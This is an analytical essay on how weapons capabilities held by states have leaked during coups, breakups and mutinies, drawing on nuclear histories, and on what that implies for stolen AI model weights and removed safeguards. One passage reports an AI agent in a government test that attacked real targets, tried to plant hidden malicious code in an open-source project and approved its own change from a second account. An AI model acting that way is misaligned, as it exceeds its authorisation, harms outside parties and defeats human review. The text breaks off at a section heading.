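# How weapons capabilities held by states leak through collapse, defection and rogue units, and what this implies for stolen AI weights

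## What state-held capabilities are and why their leakage matters for AI

Governments hold some means of doing harm that hardly anyone else has. Nuclear warheads are a familiar example, as are the uranium and plutonium in them. Several states have also kept cultures of dangerous pathogens, employed scientists who could turn them into weapons, and written software for breaking into computers. A state occasionally loses control of one of these capabilities because its government falls and the guards leave, a scientist defects, or a military unit starts acting on its own. The breakup of the Soviet Union in 1991, which left nuclear weapons in four successor states, made such losses a subject of research and policy.

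OpenAI and Anthropic, the American developers of ChatGPT and Claude, store each of their models as a set of files, and security specialists doubt that either company could stop a determined government from copying them. A government that did so would then have to keep control of the files, as it already must with its warheads. No such theft by a state is publicly known. Any claim about how stolen models might escape from a state is therefore an inference from weapons, and some weapons are a better guide than others.

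### Three routes out of a state's hands

A *holding* is a stock of weapons, material, pathogens, software or AI model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) in a state's possession. *Custody* is physical or technical control over a holding, as distinct from the legal authority to use it. A sergeant with the key to a bunker has custody of the shells inside, regardless of who has the right to order their use. *Leakage* occurs when a capability passes from the state that holds it to people whom that state did not authorise to have it. A government that deliberately arms a foreign militia has therefore not leaked its weapons, even if the results are disastrous. With AI, leakage occurs when a government steals a model and then loses it to somebody else. The original theft from a private company does not count, because no state held the model.

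Collapse is the most visible route. It begins in *acute turmoil*, meaning a coup, an attempted coup, an armed mutiny, a civil war or a breakup that puts command of the state in dispute. Weapons capabilities can then leak without anyone intending it. Wages stop, guards leave and the inventory goes out of date, or the guards stay but no longer know whose orders to follow.

A *defector* leaves one state's service for another and takes secret knowledge along. This can happen even when the state is stable, and one person's access is enough. An insider can use the same access to sell or publish a file without leaving his job.

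Capabilities can also leak through a *rogue unit*, a military, intelligence or research body that acts against its government's orders or without any. The locks may work and the guards may be at their posts, but the guards themselves are using the weapons. So fences and regular pay, which protect a depot against looters, do much less against the regiment that runs it.

### Five kinds of holding

The consequences of a leak depend a good deal on the physical form of what leaked. An assembled weapon is the easiest to track because it has a serial number and leaves an empty cradle when it goes missing. Many nuclear weapons also carry a permissive action link (PAL), a coded lock that prevents anyone from arming the weapon without authorisation, so a thief may be unable to use a stolen one. A thief who defeats the lock can still detonate the weapon only once.

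Inspectors can also track fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that sustains a bomb's chain reaction, by weight. Highly enriched uranium (HEU) contains at least 20 percent uranium-235, and weapons normally use uranium enriched to about 90 percent. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the international nuclear inspectorate, treats HEU containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as roughly enough for one bomb. Unlike a warhead, that amount can be stolen gradually, because a factory that processes tonnes of material never accounts for every gram. A patient worker can take small amounts that fall within the measurement error, but cannot make more of the material.

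A pathogen culture doesn't have that limit. Someone with one vial can grow as much as they want, and the stock it came from may not look any smaller. But growing it takes skill, and a badly stored culture dies or weakens.

Expertise of this kind is itself a capability that a state holds. Much of it is *tacit knowledge*, which people learn through practice and teamwork and which written instructions do not convey. A large weapons programme spreads its expertise over hundreds of specialists, so one who leaves can pass on only part of it, no faster than they can teach, and only to students who have equipment to practise on. But a state cannot physically secure expertise without confining the people who have it.

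Software and model weights can be copied exactly, at almost no cost. The original stays in place, so an inventory after the theft shows nothing missing. Seizing one copy leaves any others intact. Hacking tools and weights differ in how long they stay useful. A hacking tool usually depends on a flaw in someone else's product, and it loses most of its value once the vendor fixes the flaw and customers install the fix. Weights don't depend on such a flaw, so a stolen model keeps working as it did on the day of the theft and loses value only when better models arrive. It does need hardware to run on, and the largest models need a lot of expensive hardware, which is the closest thing weights have to a physical limit.

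### Weights and the safeguards around them

Producing a model's weights takes months of expensive computation. Once the weights exist, anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model without the developer's consent or knowledge. *Safeguards* are the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests. The training builds a tendency to refuse into the weights, but someone with a copy can train it away. The filters are separate programs that the developer runs around the model, and a thief can run the model without them.

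Anthropic's system card (2026) describes Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as two configurations of one model. Their weights are identical, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by the security blog ai.rud.is on the company's own risk assessment. Fable 5, the general release, has a broader set of blocking classifiers, which are programs that screen traffic and stop dangerous exchanges. Mythos 5 is available by invitation only, but a thief who copied Fable 5's weights would have Mythos 5 as well.

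In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute gave some idea of how such a model behaves with its safeguards off. According to ai.rud.is, the institute ran one challenge 122 times across several models, with live internet access. In ten runs a model acted on its own against real targets, and Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions. In the most serious, an agent tried to add hidden malicious code to an open-source project and used a second account to approve its own change. Nobody had authorised attacks on outsiders, so even a state that stole a model only to study it would have to contain it.

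### How well the companies guard their weights

The usual scale for measuring a developer's security comes from RAND, an American nonprofit research organisation. Its five levels rank protection by the most capable attacker it can withstand. The bottom two levels cover amateurs and professional hackers looking for easy targets. A developer at level 3 can keep out criminal syndicates. Levels 4 and 5 cover attackers who work for governments, with level 5 reserved for the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

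On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that security reviews put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. Anthropic disputed this, objecting that RAND made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Reuters could not verify the newspaper's report. Brianna Rosen, a former US National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, told the Financial Times that they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3".

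The objection is partly fair, because an outsider can miss internal controls, and these may well move the rating by a fraction of a level. But Anthropic's own account supports the same conclusion about whether the company could stop a state. Its current protections follow a standard called ASL-3. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) records that Anthropic introduced the standard with its model Claude Opus 4. According to an appendix to Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, the protections cover criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. The appendix excludes sophisticated insiders and state attackers with new chains of "zero-day" flaws, which are flaws the software's makers do not yet know about. Anthropic adds that no frontier developer meets the bar for stopping such attackers.

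The appendix lists ten controls, which ai.rud.is covers. One caps the bandwidth out of the network. The weights of a large model fill an enormous file, so a slow connection makes stealing them take longer and discovery more likely. Another control requires two people to approve any access to the weights. The public version omits caveats on six of the controls without identifying which six.

Anthropic expects protecting model weights to get harder. New computing capacity comes online at suppliers whose security varies. Each time a developer closes an easier way to get at a model's abilities, for instance by checking customers' identities more strictly, stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive.

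The security measures Rosen lists in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) include isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and limiting employees' access. All of these could slow the development of models, so companies in a race have a reason to put them off. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thinks the government should compel the labs to do more.

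### The record of theft so far

The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert assessment, found no confirmed public case of model weight theft as of December 2025. None appears to have come to light in the year since. The December 2026 coverage of the security reviews mentioned none, though any such case would have been clearly relevant.

AI companies have had lesser losses. In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took private information about its technology, according to attacksurfaceai's *Closing the AI Security Gap*. In April 2026 Anthropic learned that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key, which let them use Mythos Preview, then among its most capable models, for roughly two weeks. They could query the model, but The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters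 off* confirms that nobody took the weights. Anthropic cut off the contractors' access within 90 minutes of learning of the breach, which it could not have done if they had copied the weights.

Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, is harder to classify. In September 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese firms of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on an industrial scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). This is not weight theft, because the copier imitates some of the model's abilities without obtaining its weights. It can still cause some of the same problems, since the imitation may have dangerous abilities of the original without the safeguards.

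A lack of known thefts is also weaker evidence of security for weights than it would be for warheads. Copying weights leaves the originals in place, and a company that does not claim it can stop a state's best hackers cannot be sure it has noticed them.

### Who can steal and who would misuse

Governments with large hacking services can probably get past defenses at Level 3 on the RAND scale. Criminal gangs mostly cannot, and neither, presumably, can the small sects and terrorist groups that might want to kill very large numbers of people at random.

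The governments have reasons not to help such groups. A pandemic would reach their own citizens, an attack traced to a model they stole would invite retaliation, and sharing the model would reduce their advantage. A state that steals a model may still use it for espionage, sabotage or its own weapons programme. But the people who would use the weights for mass killing are mostly not the people who can steal them, and they could obtain the weights if these leaked from the state.

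A rough estimate in Anthropic's August report helps show how much that could matter. It concerns well-resourced actors acquiring new biological weapons worse than any known. According to *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, Anthropic gives each such actor a 1 to 10 percent chance of trying, each attempt a 1 to 10 percent chance of success, and each success a 5 to 20 percent chance per decade of ending in use. Multiplying these gives a chance between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for one actor. The overall range thezvi reports, 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, is ten times higher at both ends, which would fit about ten actors.

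thezvi finds several of these inputs too low, above all for large nations and for accidental release, and the exact values deserve little trust. The last factor is the interesting one. Five to 20 percent is a plausible guess for a government that builds a terrible weapon and keeps it in store. For a sect that made one in order to release it, the figure would be close to 100. The sect's chance of success would be far lower than a government's, and how far a leaked model would raise it is the part nobody knows.

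Anthropic assumes that well-resourced groups gain little from AI for weapons that already exist, because they could do the work without it. If that is right, nearly all the added danger comes from weaker groups, which would need a leak to get an unguarded frontier model. thezvi mostly rejects this distinction, arguing that making a hard task much easier matters for well-resourced groups too.

The mismatch could become less important because weak attackers are getting stronger. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes hackers who use AI to work faster and across more targets with fewer resources. A criminal group with such help might one day steal weights directly, without a state's involvement, and companies at or just below level 3 have little margin against it.

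The other is the spread of open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. If these match the restricted models, a leak adds nothing. The blogger at ai.rud.is already rates one of them, GLM 5.3, as equal to Mythos 5, but this is an opinion without a test behind it. Even if it is right, a leak could still matter, because developers don't always sell their best models. Anthropic told Axios that it trains exploratory models it never intends to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). One of them, which the risk report calls Model 2, is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, and staff use it heavily for coding and generating data. A thief inside Anthropic's network would presumably look for Model 2 first.

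## How nuclear weapons were controlled during coups and breakups

No rebel or mutineer is publicly known to have got away with a nuclear warhead, though several have been close to one. *Nuclear Weapons Security Crises* (Sokolski and Tertrais, 2013) collects four histories of such moments, by Bruno Tertrais on France, Mark Stokes on China, Nikolai Sokov on the Soviet Union and Feroz Hassan Khan on Pakistan. Most of the good outcomes came about because somebody had already moved the weapons to a safer store, because coded locks meant that seizing a weapon was not enough to use it, or because an officer refused a rebel's request. Luck also helped, though it is hard to judge how much. In *Beyond Crises*, a chapter of the same book, Bunn points out that outsiders mostly do not know how close these governments came to losing control, or what the people who wanted the weapons planned to do with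 them.

### Custody, launch authority and locks

Sokov identifies five ways a state can lose control of nuclear weapons. Two are physical: outsiders such as terrorists or a political movement may capture the weapons, or the state may break up and leave their ownership unclear. The other three concern the power to fire them: leaders may lose the means of sending orders to the forces, and their authority may pass to someone else; officers in charge of the weapons may become able to use them without permission; or unauthorised people may get into the command system. Sokov counts at least four of the five in the Soviet Union and its successors between January 1990 and May 1992.

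Governments want nuclear weapons that always fire on a proper order and never fire without one, but measures that serve one aim can undermine the other. Scattering the weapons and delegating launch authority in advance help keep them usable after a surprise attack. Storing them in one place and holding the codes centrally protects them from thieves and mutineers, but lets an enemy disable the arsenal with fewer strikes.

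The coded locks known as permissive action links (PALs) came out of a 1960 inspection of bases in Europe by a team from the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. Bunn recounts that at one base the team found aircraft with foreign pilots, loaded with live American weapons and ready to take off, and that the only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. PALs spread slowly, and in the early 1980s about half the American weapons in Europe still had old four-digit combination locks. Reid Pauly and Scott Sagan, who comment on the cases for Sokolski and Tertrais, add that even the best PAL only delays a thief, who can also go after the material inside the weapon.

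### The test device at Reggan, 1961

On the night of 21 April 1961, four French generals who opposed Algerian independence began a coup in Algiers. Soldiers and scientists were preparing France's fourth nuclear test at Reggan, in the Sahara. General Jean Thiry, who commanded the test group, had the device. Maurice Challe, the coup's leader and a fellow air force general, telephoned Thiry to ask him not to explode it. "Keep it for us, it will always be useful," Challe told him, according to Yves Rocard, one of the physicists behind the French bomb.

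Charles de Gaulle's government instead brought the test forward. It had originally been due on or after 24 April, but the French atomic energy commission had postponed it to 1 May because the device was not ready. Thiry wavered, or at least kept his intentions vague. The commander of French forces in the Sahara, who had sided with the rebels, was urging him to wait, while the commission's engineers urged him to go ahead. Some of the armoured troops at Reggan openly sympathised with the coup.

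He chose the morning of 25 April for the test. The technical director sent out a heavily guarded decoy convoy while an engineer drove the nuclear core across the desert to the firing tower in his own Citroën 2CV. The device exploded at 6:05 with a yield of about one kiloton, though its designers had expected 6 to 18. Nobody at Reggan knew that the generals in Algiers had given up about four hours earlier.

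Donald Brennan, who brought the episode into the strategic literature in 1968, wrote that France had fired the device to keep it from the rebels. Brian Jenkins, a terrorism specialist, later talked to former French officials and concluded that this had never happened. Tertrais's view falls between the two. Three men who had worked close to de Gaulle said that he wanted to show the rebels and the world who governed France. If he had mainly feared a seizure, he could have ordered the device fired at once or wrecked. People at Reggan did fear a seizure, though, which helps explain why Thiry went ahead in a sandstorm that would normally have postponed the test. Memoirs and interviews establish the sequence of events fairly well, but the motives are less certain because the available presidential archives give no details.

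The rebels could hardly have used the device as a weapon. Automatic equipment in the tower, about 50 kilometres from the stores, carried out the final assembly, and the military held the key that started it. Anyone who took the device would have needed to build a new mechanism to assemble and fire it. It is not known whether the French chose this arrangement for security or for technical convenience. Even so, the rebels would have benefited from a headline saying they had the bomb, and this was prevented mostly because one hesitant general sided with the government.

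### Factions inside the Chinese programme, 1966 to 1967

In China, some of the people fighting over the nuclear programme worked in it. Mao Zedong had launched the Cultural Revolution, a campaign against supposed enemies of socialism that set young Red Guards against officials across the country. According to Stokes, by September 1966 it had split the engineers into rival camps at the 221 Factory in Qinghai Province, the centre of warhead research and production.

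The next month the new missile force, the Second Artillery, fired a missile with a live 12-kiloton warhead over populated country to a target zone in Xinjiang, where it exploded as planned. Nie Rongzhen, who headed the weapons programme, later wrote that if the warhead had fallen short or exploded early, the consequences would have been "too ghastly to contemplate". Stokes's own evidence fits a reckless test carried out under political pressure better than a mutiny, though some observers thought the launch was unauthorised. Nie called it an "assignment", and the missile troops would have needed help from 22 Base, the separate organisation that held the warheads in peacetime.

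The attempts to take over nuclear sites during China's Cultural Revolution are more worrying. In January 1967 a radical group from a military institute in Harbin, led by Mao's nephew, set out to occupy nuclear facilities, but Nie Rongzhen, who ran the nuclear weapons programme, had it intercepted. In February the military commander of Xinjiang threatened to seize the Lop Nor test site unless Mao restrained the Red Guards. Radicals from the 221 Factory, which built nuclear weapons in Qinghai, also helped occupy a newspaper building in the provincial capital that month, and the army killed 169 people when it took the building back. Premier Zhou Enlai put Qinghai under martial law on 5 March and sent troops to run the factory. China tested its first hydrogen bomb three months later.

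By 1969 the army had begun moving the central warhead store to tunnels in the mountains of inland Shaanxi Province. Stokes thinks the unrest may have prompted the move, but fear of a Soviet attack could explain it equally well, and surveyors had already identified the area as a possible site in 1958. Warheads and missiles have had separate keepers ever since, even after the Second Artillery took over 22 Base in 1979. This arrangement leaves China more exposed to a first strike and heavily reliant on railways to move warheads, which are easiest to steal in transit.

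Stokes had little documentation, and he does not show that any faction ever obtained a warhead. But an organisation independent of both the factory and the missile troops held the weapons throughout, so a faction that took control of either would still not have had the stockpile.

### Baku, 1990, and the Soviet withdrawal

In January 1990 the Soviet authorities were losing control of Baku, the capital of Azerbaijan. The Popular Front, a loose nationalist movement, wanted independence, and some of its followers reportedly also wanted the nuclear weapons stored in the republic. Sokov heard what happened at a nearby military airfield from an anonymous participant in the summer of 1991, and a second source from a different agency confirmed the outline that autumn.

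By this account, at least three bombers had come to fly the weapons to Russia. A crowd of mostly women, children and old men got onto the airfield and stood on the runway, and people at the base then heard that armed men were approaching in trucks or buses. The captain of the lead aircraft ordered his gunner to fire its automatic cannon into the runway. The gunner started close to the bomber and gradually raised his aim, cutting a trench in the concrete towards the crowd. The people scattered and the bombers took off. The book's preface describes shots fired at the crowd during the Soviet collapse, but Sokov's sources date the incident nearly two years earlier and say the gunner fired to scare people away.

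The evidence for two other stories from the same weeks is weaker. A Russian journalist, Mikhail Khodarenok, described an attack on a nuclear unit of the air defence forces, which had dug trenches in advance and repelled it. Nobody has confirmed this independently. The writers Leslie and Andrew Cockburn reported a 24-hour battle at a naval base that stored nuclear torpedoes. Sokov isn't sure there were any such torpedoes on the Caspian, where the Soviet navy had no major enemy to use them on. The two reports may describe the same fight. It is also unknown whether the weapons around Baku had PALs. There is reasonable evidence that the army flew nuclear weapons out past a hostile crowd. The people at the base believed somebody had organised an attempt to seize the weapons, but this remains unproven.

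The events in Baku persuaded Moscow to remove tactical nuclear weapons, which are shorter-range weapons meant for battlefield use, from almost all the outlying republics. The army did this in near-total secrecy throughout 1990 and probably into early 1991, sending most of the weapons to central stores that were better fortified and more heavily guarded than the depots attached to ordinary units. By the spring of 1991, Sokov believes, only Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan still had any. The other eleven republics therefore had no warheads to bargain with or lose when the union dissolved that December.

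Six months later this might not have been possible. In early October 1991 two prominent Soviet scientists urged Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet president, to use an American disarmament proposal as an occasion to bring the remaining weapons back to Russia. Foreign Ministry experts advised against trying, because Kazakhstan and Ukraine had made clear that they would object. The government still commanded the forces that held the weapons but no longer felt able to decide where to keep them.

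In the rush, planners often sent weapons to whichever store was nearest or had space, and record-keeping was often poor, according to serving and retired officers who spoke to Sokov. Some stores held more warheads than the rules allowed, and their staff struggled to keep storage conditions within safe limits. Fixing this took about fifteen years.

The bad records became a scandal in 1997, when Alexander Lebed, a retired general who had briefly been secretary of Russia's Security Council, announced that a commission he had set up in 1996 had found only 48 of 132 portable nuclear devices. He later gave several other totals. In 2001 the head of the 12th Main Directorate, the part of the defence ministry that looks after nuclear weapons, disclosed that Russia had eliminated all such devices. The head of Lebed's commission said in 2004 that it had finally matched the records to the weapons. Sokov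 accepts both statements, and no credible sign of a missing warhead has appeared. But apparently nobody had checked the records against the stored weapons before 1996, so for about four years after the tactical weapons were returned to Russia, it might not have noticed if one was missing.

Warheads were counted best in Ukraine, where mutual suspicion produced better records than routine procedures had. Ukraine halted warhead shipments to Russia in February 1992, complaining that Russia would not let it watch the weapons being destroyed. Under the agreement that restarted the shipments, officials from both countries checked each warhead's serial number against the logs in Moscow.

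### Three days without the launch console, August 1991

During the August 1991 coup against Gorbachev, the troops of the 12th Main Directorate kept custody of the warheads, but for three days the wrong people had the authority to use them.

Since 1983 Soviet leaders had carried portable consoles called Chegets, which connected them to Kazbek, the nuclear command network. There were three, for the president, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff. According to Sokov, the president could use his to put the forces on higher alert and, once the early-warning system had detected an American launch, to send the codes that unblocked the order to fire. The other two were normally for consultation, but they could authorise a launch if the forces were already on alert and the president's console had been out of contact for a long time. This arrangement let the country retaliate if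 its president was dead, but cutting his telephone lines could also transfer his launch authority to the other two.

The plotters cut Gorbachev off from his nuclear console at 4:32 in the afternoon of 18 August, at his holiday house in Crimea. He got it back about 73 hours later. The plotters included the defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, and the head of the KGB, which controlled the president's bodyguards and communications. Sokov concludes that the plot needed only three people to collude: Yazov, the KGB head and the chief of the general staff.

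On the morning of 19 August the plotters raised the alert level of the nuclear forces. A submarine commander later recalled that all the strategic submarines of the Northern Fleet were made ready to launch, including those at the pier. A navigator at an air base near Khabarovsk, in the Far East, said nuclear weapons were loaded onto his regiment's aircraft for the first time he could remember. Each crew received two envelopes, one with target information and the other with codes for arming the weapons, and a PAL does not stop people who can send out the codes.

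If the navigator's story is true, the order bypassed the air force commander, Yevgeni Shaposhnikov, who openly opposed the coup. But the story comes from a 2011 blog entry. Tertrais cites a more reassuring account, in which the heads of the three strategic services cut the plotters off from the command network and the commander of the rocket forces visibly lowered the alert of his mobile missiles. Both accounts could be true if the commanders acted after that morning's alert, which stayed at its highest level for only hours. The motive for moving the missiles is disputed, since another writer thinks their crews returned to base so that superiors could watch them more closely.

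It is also uncertain whether the plotters could have started a nuclear war. Sokov can't tell whether Kazbek would have accepted a launch order without a warning of attack. Pauly and Sagan, relying on the journalist David Hoffman's history of the Soviet arsenal, believe that the Soviet leader could order a first strike and that the plotters therefore plausibly could have too. The details that would settle the question are still classified.

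Moscow dealt with this by dividing up the KGB. The president's bodyguards became a separate service in September 1991, and in December Russian President Boris Yeltsin created another for government communications. The three consoles stayed with the same three offices. According to an account that Tertrais repeats, the chief of Yeltsin's security service took Yeltsin's console from him when he had a heart attack in November 1995.

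### Ukraine, 1991 to 1992

After the Soviet Union dissolved, a joint command of the successor states controlled its nuclear forces for several months. Shaposhnikov, who headed the command, and his chief of staff held two of the three nuclear command consoles. They reported to four heads of state but in practice answered to none of them. Yeltsin held the third console. He was supposed to consult the leaders of Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan by a special telephone before any launch, but they could not stop him. By March 1992, Russian officials who reported only to Yeltsin held all three consoles.

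Control of the nuclear forces in Ukraine depended on which state their personnel swore allegiance to. Shaposhnikov ordered the troops in Russia to swear allegiance to Russia, and a copy of the cable went to Ukraine, supposedly by mistake. In mid-February about half the officers of a heavy bomber division at Uzin swore allegiance to Ukraine instead. Its commander said he had refused an order to fly the bombers to Russia. On 5 April President Leonid Kravchuk claimed administrative command of all strategic forces on Ukrainian soil, and by the end of the month their officers had taken the Ukrainian oath. The staff of two warhead stores at air bases took it in May, and the remaining storage staff followed by 1993. Ukraine thus gained physical control of nuclear weapons without moving any of them.

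Ukraine did not have the arming codes, and the 12th Main Directorate had erased the targeting data from the warheads of air-launched cruise missiles before their custodians changed sides. Russian missile experts thought Ukraine could take operational control in nine months, which agrees with Pauly and Sagan's view that permissive action links (PALs) only delay unauthorized use. Other factors affected what Ukraine did with that time. A study by its own military staff in the autumn of 1991 had found that the long-range missiles on its territory could not hit anything closer than the Urals, so they could not threaten Moscow, and that retargeting them would mean taking over the whole command system. Maintaining the warheads required an industry that Ukraine could not afford to build. The United States also pressed hard for the weapons to go to Russia, and they had all gone by 1996.

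According to an unconfirmed report that Sokov passes on, a physics institute in Kharkiv, Ukraine, asked one of the two main Soviet weapons laboratories in December 1991 for its manuals on maintaining and refurbishing nuclear warheads, and received them. The institute had worked on the Soviet bomb from the early days, and the laboratory apparently handled the request as routine. Guards and coded locks could not prevent a leak like this, in which staff sent documents to an institute they did not yet think of as foreign.

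Sokov places Ukraine in several of his categories because a state had broken up, the military was no longer under political control, and Kyiv was trying to gain a veto over launches from its territory. He mainly concludes that governments did not decide the outcome alone. Once the state that officers have sworn to serve disappears, they can choose whom to obey, and they take their weapons with them. He judges that even individual units made this choice, and that their only real limitation was lacking the codes.

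### Pakistan's coups

Pakistan has had more changes of regime than any other nuclear state, and Khan argues that control of its weapons held through all of them. When the military ruler Zia-ul-Haq died in a plane crash in 1988, the presidency passed to Ghulam Ishaq Khan, a civil servant who had helped oversee the nuclear programme since the 1970s. When he and the prime minister had to resign in 1993, he gave the secret nuclear files to the head of the army because he did not trust the interim government with them. By the time General Pervez Musharraf seized power in October 1999, in the first coup after Pakistan's nuclear tests, the army had been coordinating the programme for six years. Musharraf had created the Strategic Plans Division, which runs the programme, after becoming army chief in 1998.

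Feroz Khan is a retired brigadier who once worked in that division, so he knows the system well and has some stake in its reputation. The bigger problem with his argument is that these were mild tests. The leaders of a united army carried out the 1999 coup, and the army already controlled the weapons, so they did not have to change hands. An army split into hostile camps would be a much harder test. Pakistan had a hint of such a split in 1995, when it arrested 40 officers over a coup plot led by a general with alleged links to Islamist groups. Gregory Giles, another commentator in the volume, also doubts that the handovers of 1988 and 1993 followed any plan. To him they look like arrangements the army fell back on by default. Pakistan's firm control of its warheads also did not extend to the designs and equipment that the scientist A. Q. Khan sold abroad.

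Pakistan's nuclear weapons are safest from thieves in guarded stores, separate from their missiles, but safest from an Indian attack when fully assembled and out on the roads. Pauly and Sagan worry that a militant group could attack India and so push the government to assemble and move the weapons, which would make them easier to steal.

### Incirlik and the Wagner mutiny

During the attempted coup in Turkey in July 2016, tanker aircraft from Incirlik air base refuelled the rebels' fighters. The United States was thought to keep about 50 nuclear bombs at the base, in vaults under American guard. The Turkish government cut the base's outside power and arrested its Turkish commander, a general, as a suspected plotter. No public evidence suggests that anyone tried to reach the bombs, but they spent a night on a base whose commander was apparently in revolt against his government. The American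 guards and the coded locks on the bombs (PALs) could protect them for a while, but could not put the base back under loyal command.

In June 2023 Wagner, a Russian mercenary company, mutinied, occupied the city of Rostov-on-Don and sent a column towards Moscow. The following month Reuters reported that some of its fighters had turned off towards Voronezh-45, a nuclear weapons store. Kyrylo Budanov, then Ukraine's head of military intelligence, told the agency that they had reached the site, hoping to take small Soviet-era nuclear devices, but had found the doors shut. Reuters could not confirm that they got there, and American officials said they had seen no sign that any weapons were at risk. Budanov had a strong motive to embarrass Moscow. The devices he described also sound like those Russia declared eliminated in 2001, so the fighters, if they went at all, may have been after weapons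 that no longer existed.

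## What the record of turmoil implies for forecasts

A forecaster estimating the chance that a state in upheaval will lose a nuclear weapon can start from a *reference class*, a set of past cases similar enough to the future one to supply a starting probability. Tertrais offered a simple one in his 2013 introduction to Sokolski and Tertrais, counting nine states that had built nuclear weapons. Four (France, China, Pakistan and the Soviet Union or Russia) had gone through severe political crises that affected the security of the weapons or control over their use. The other five were the United States, Britain, South Africa, India and North Korea.

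Tertrais left out Israel, which almost certainly has nuclear weapons but does not admit it. With Israel included, four of ten nuclear states have had what he calls "severe crises". Nothing since 2013 has changed that fraction, because the Wagner mutiny took place in a state he had already counted and the bombs at Incirlik belong to the United States. The share is not unusually low. *What Predicts a Coup*, a summary of research by students at the London School of Economics, reports that roughly half of the world's countries have had at least one coup since 1950. The comparison is inexact, because Tertrais's category includes more than coups.

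The fraction is a poor basis for a forecast, though, because it covers crises at any time since each state built its first weapon and treats a state that had one crisis the same as one that had five. Estimating the chance of a loss in the next crisis requires counting episodes rather than states.

### Which episodes count

So far, acute turmoil has required a dispute over who commands the state. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* (2026), a guide for American officials, groups coups with succession battles and other irregular transfers of power. Including those transfers adds Pakistan's handovers of 1988 and 1993, bringing the list to twelve.

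| Episode | Reason to drop or merge it |
|---|---|
| France, 1961: generals' coup in Algiers | None |
| China, 1966–67: Cultural Revolution | Could be three separate cases |
| China, 1969–71: Lin Biao's break with Mao | No open fight for command |
| Pakistan, 1988: death of Zia | No force used |
| Soviet Union, 1990: Baku | Part of the Soviet breakup |
| Soviet Union, 1991: August coup | Part of the Soviet breakup |
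| Ukraine, 1991–92: change of allegiance | Part of the Soviet breakup |
| Pakistan, 1993: forced resignations | No force used |
| Russia, 1993: fighting in Moscow | None |
| Pakistan, 1999: Musharraf's coup | Army already held the weapons |
| Turkey, 2016: attempted coup | Weapons were American |
| Russia, 2023: Wagner mutiny | None |

Lin Biao, Mao's chosen successor, put the Chinese army on higher alert without permission. Stokes argues that Mao took this as an attempt to get control of the nuclear weapons. In Moscow in October 1993, armed supporters of the parliament attacked the General Staff building, which housed the nuclear command centre.

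A strict count would drop Lin Biao, the two Pakistani handovers and Turkey, leaving eight episodes. If episodes in one country share too much to count separately, only Tertrais's four states remain. A generous count could reach about 20 by splitting the Chinese and Ukrainian cases and adding Pakistan's foiled plot of 1995. A loose reading could also include the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, though it did not put command of the armed forces in dispute.

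The list also probably exaggerates how often turmoil reaches the weapons. Historians noticed most of these episodes because something alarming happened near a nuclear weapon, and crises in which nobody thought about the arsenal are easier to miss.

### Zero losses in twelve episodes

No one is publicly known to have stolen a warhead in any of the twelve cases. Theft is still possible, and there are two standard ways to estimate its probability.

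Laplace's rule of succession starts by treating every probability of loss between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then updates on the record. After *k* losses in *n* episodes, the chance of a loss in the next one is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). With no losses in twelve episodes, this is 1/14, or about 7 percent.

The other method is to find the highest loss rate that the record does not rule out. If each episode has a probability *p* of a loss, the chance of twelve clean episodes is (1 − *p*)^12. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/12), or about 22 percent. At any higher rate, twelve clean episodes would occur less than one time in twenty.

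| Way of counting | Episodes | Laplace's rule | 95 percent upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per state | 4 | 17% | 53% |
| Strict | 8 | 10% | 31% |
| Broad | 12 | 7% | 22% |
| Generous | 20 | 5% | 14% |

The Laplace figure depends heavily on its starting assumption. Before any evidence, the rule puts the chance of losing a warhead at 50 percent, which hardly anyone believes. The Jeffreys prior, a common alternative that gives more weight to very low and very high rates, yields about 4 percent for the same twelve episodes. The upper bound does not depend on a prior, but it is not a best guess.

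Both calculations also assume that each episode is independent and has the same odds. The three Soviet episodes fell within about two and a half years and involved many of the same officers, depots and locks, so they provide less evidence than three unrelated cases would. The odds may also differ between states. Pauly and Sagan compared the nuclear states on corruption, political stability and the security of their nuclear material, and concluded that the newer ones pose greater risks. If they are right, a clean record drawn largely from France, China and the Soviet Union is a weak guide to North Korea.

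Secrecy is a bigger problem. During the Cuban missile crisis, a Soviet submarine captain reportedly ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo. Scouras (2021), in *On Assessing the Risk of Nuclear War*, notes that this incident, one of the most serious of the crisis, became public only in 2002. In the same volume, the political scientist Bennett advises treating any public list of close calls as a lower bound. If outsiders would learn of only a fraction *d* of all losses, the clean record limits *p* × *d* instead of *p*, and the upper bound on *p* becomes 22 percent divided by *d*. If half of all losses would stay secret, the bound doubles to 44 percent.

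For warheads, *d* is probably high. A government might hide a theft for a while, but the thieves would have strong reasons to announce it, and in thirty years of searching, no one has found the portable devices that Lebed reported missing.

### Counting other outcomes

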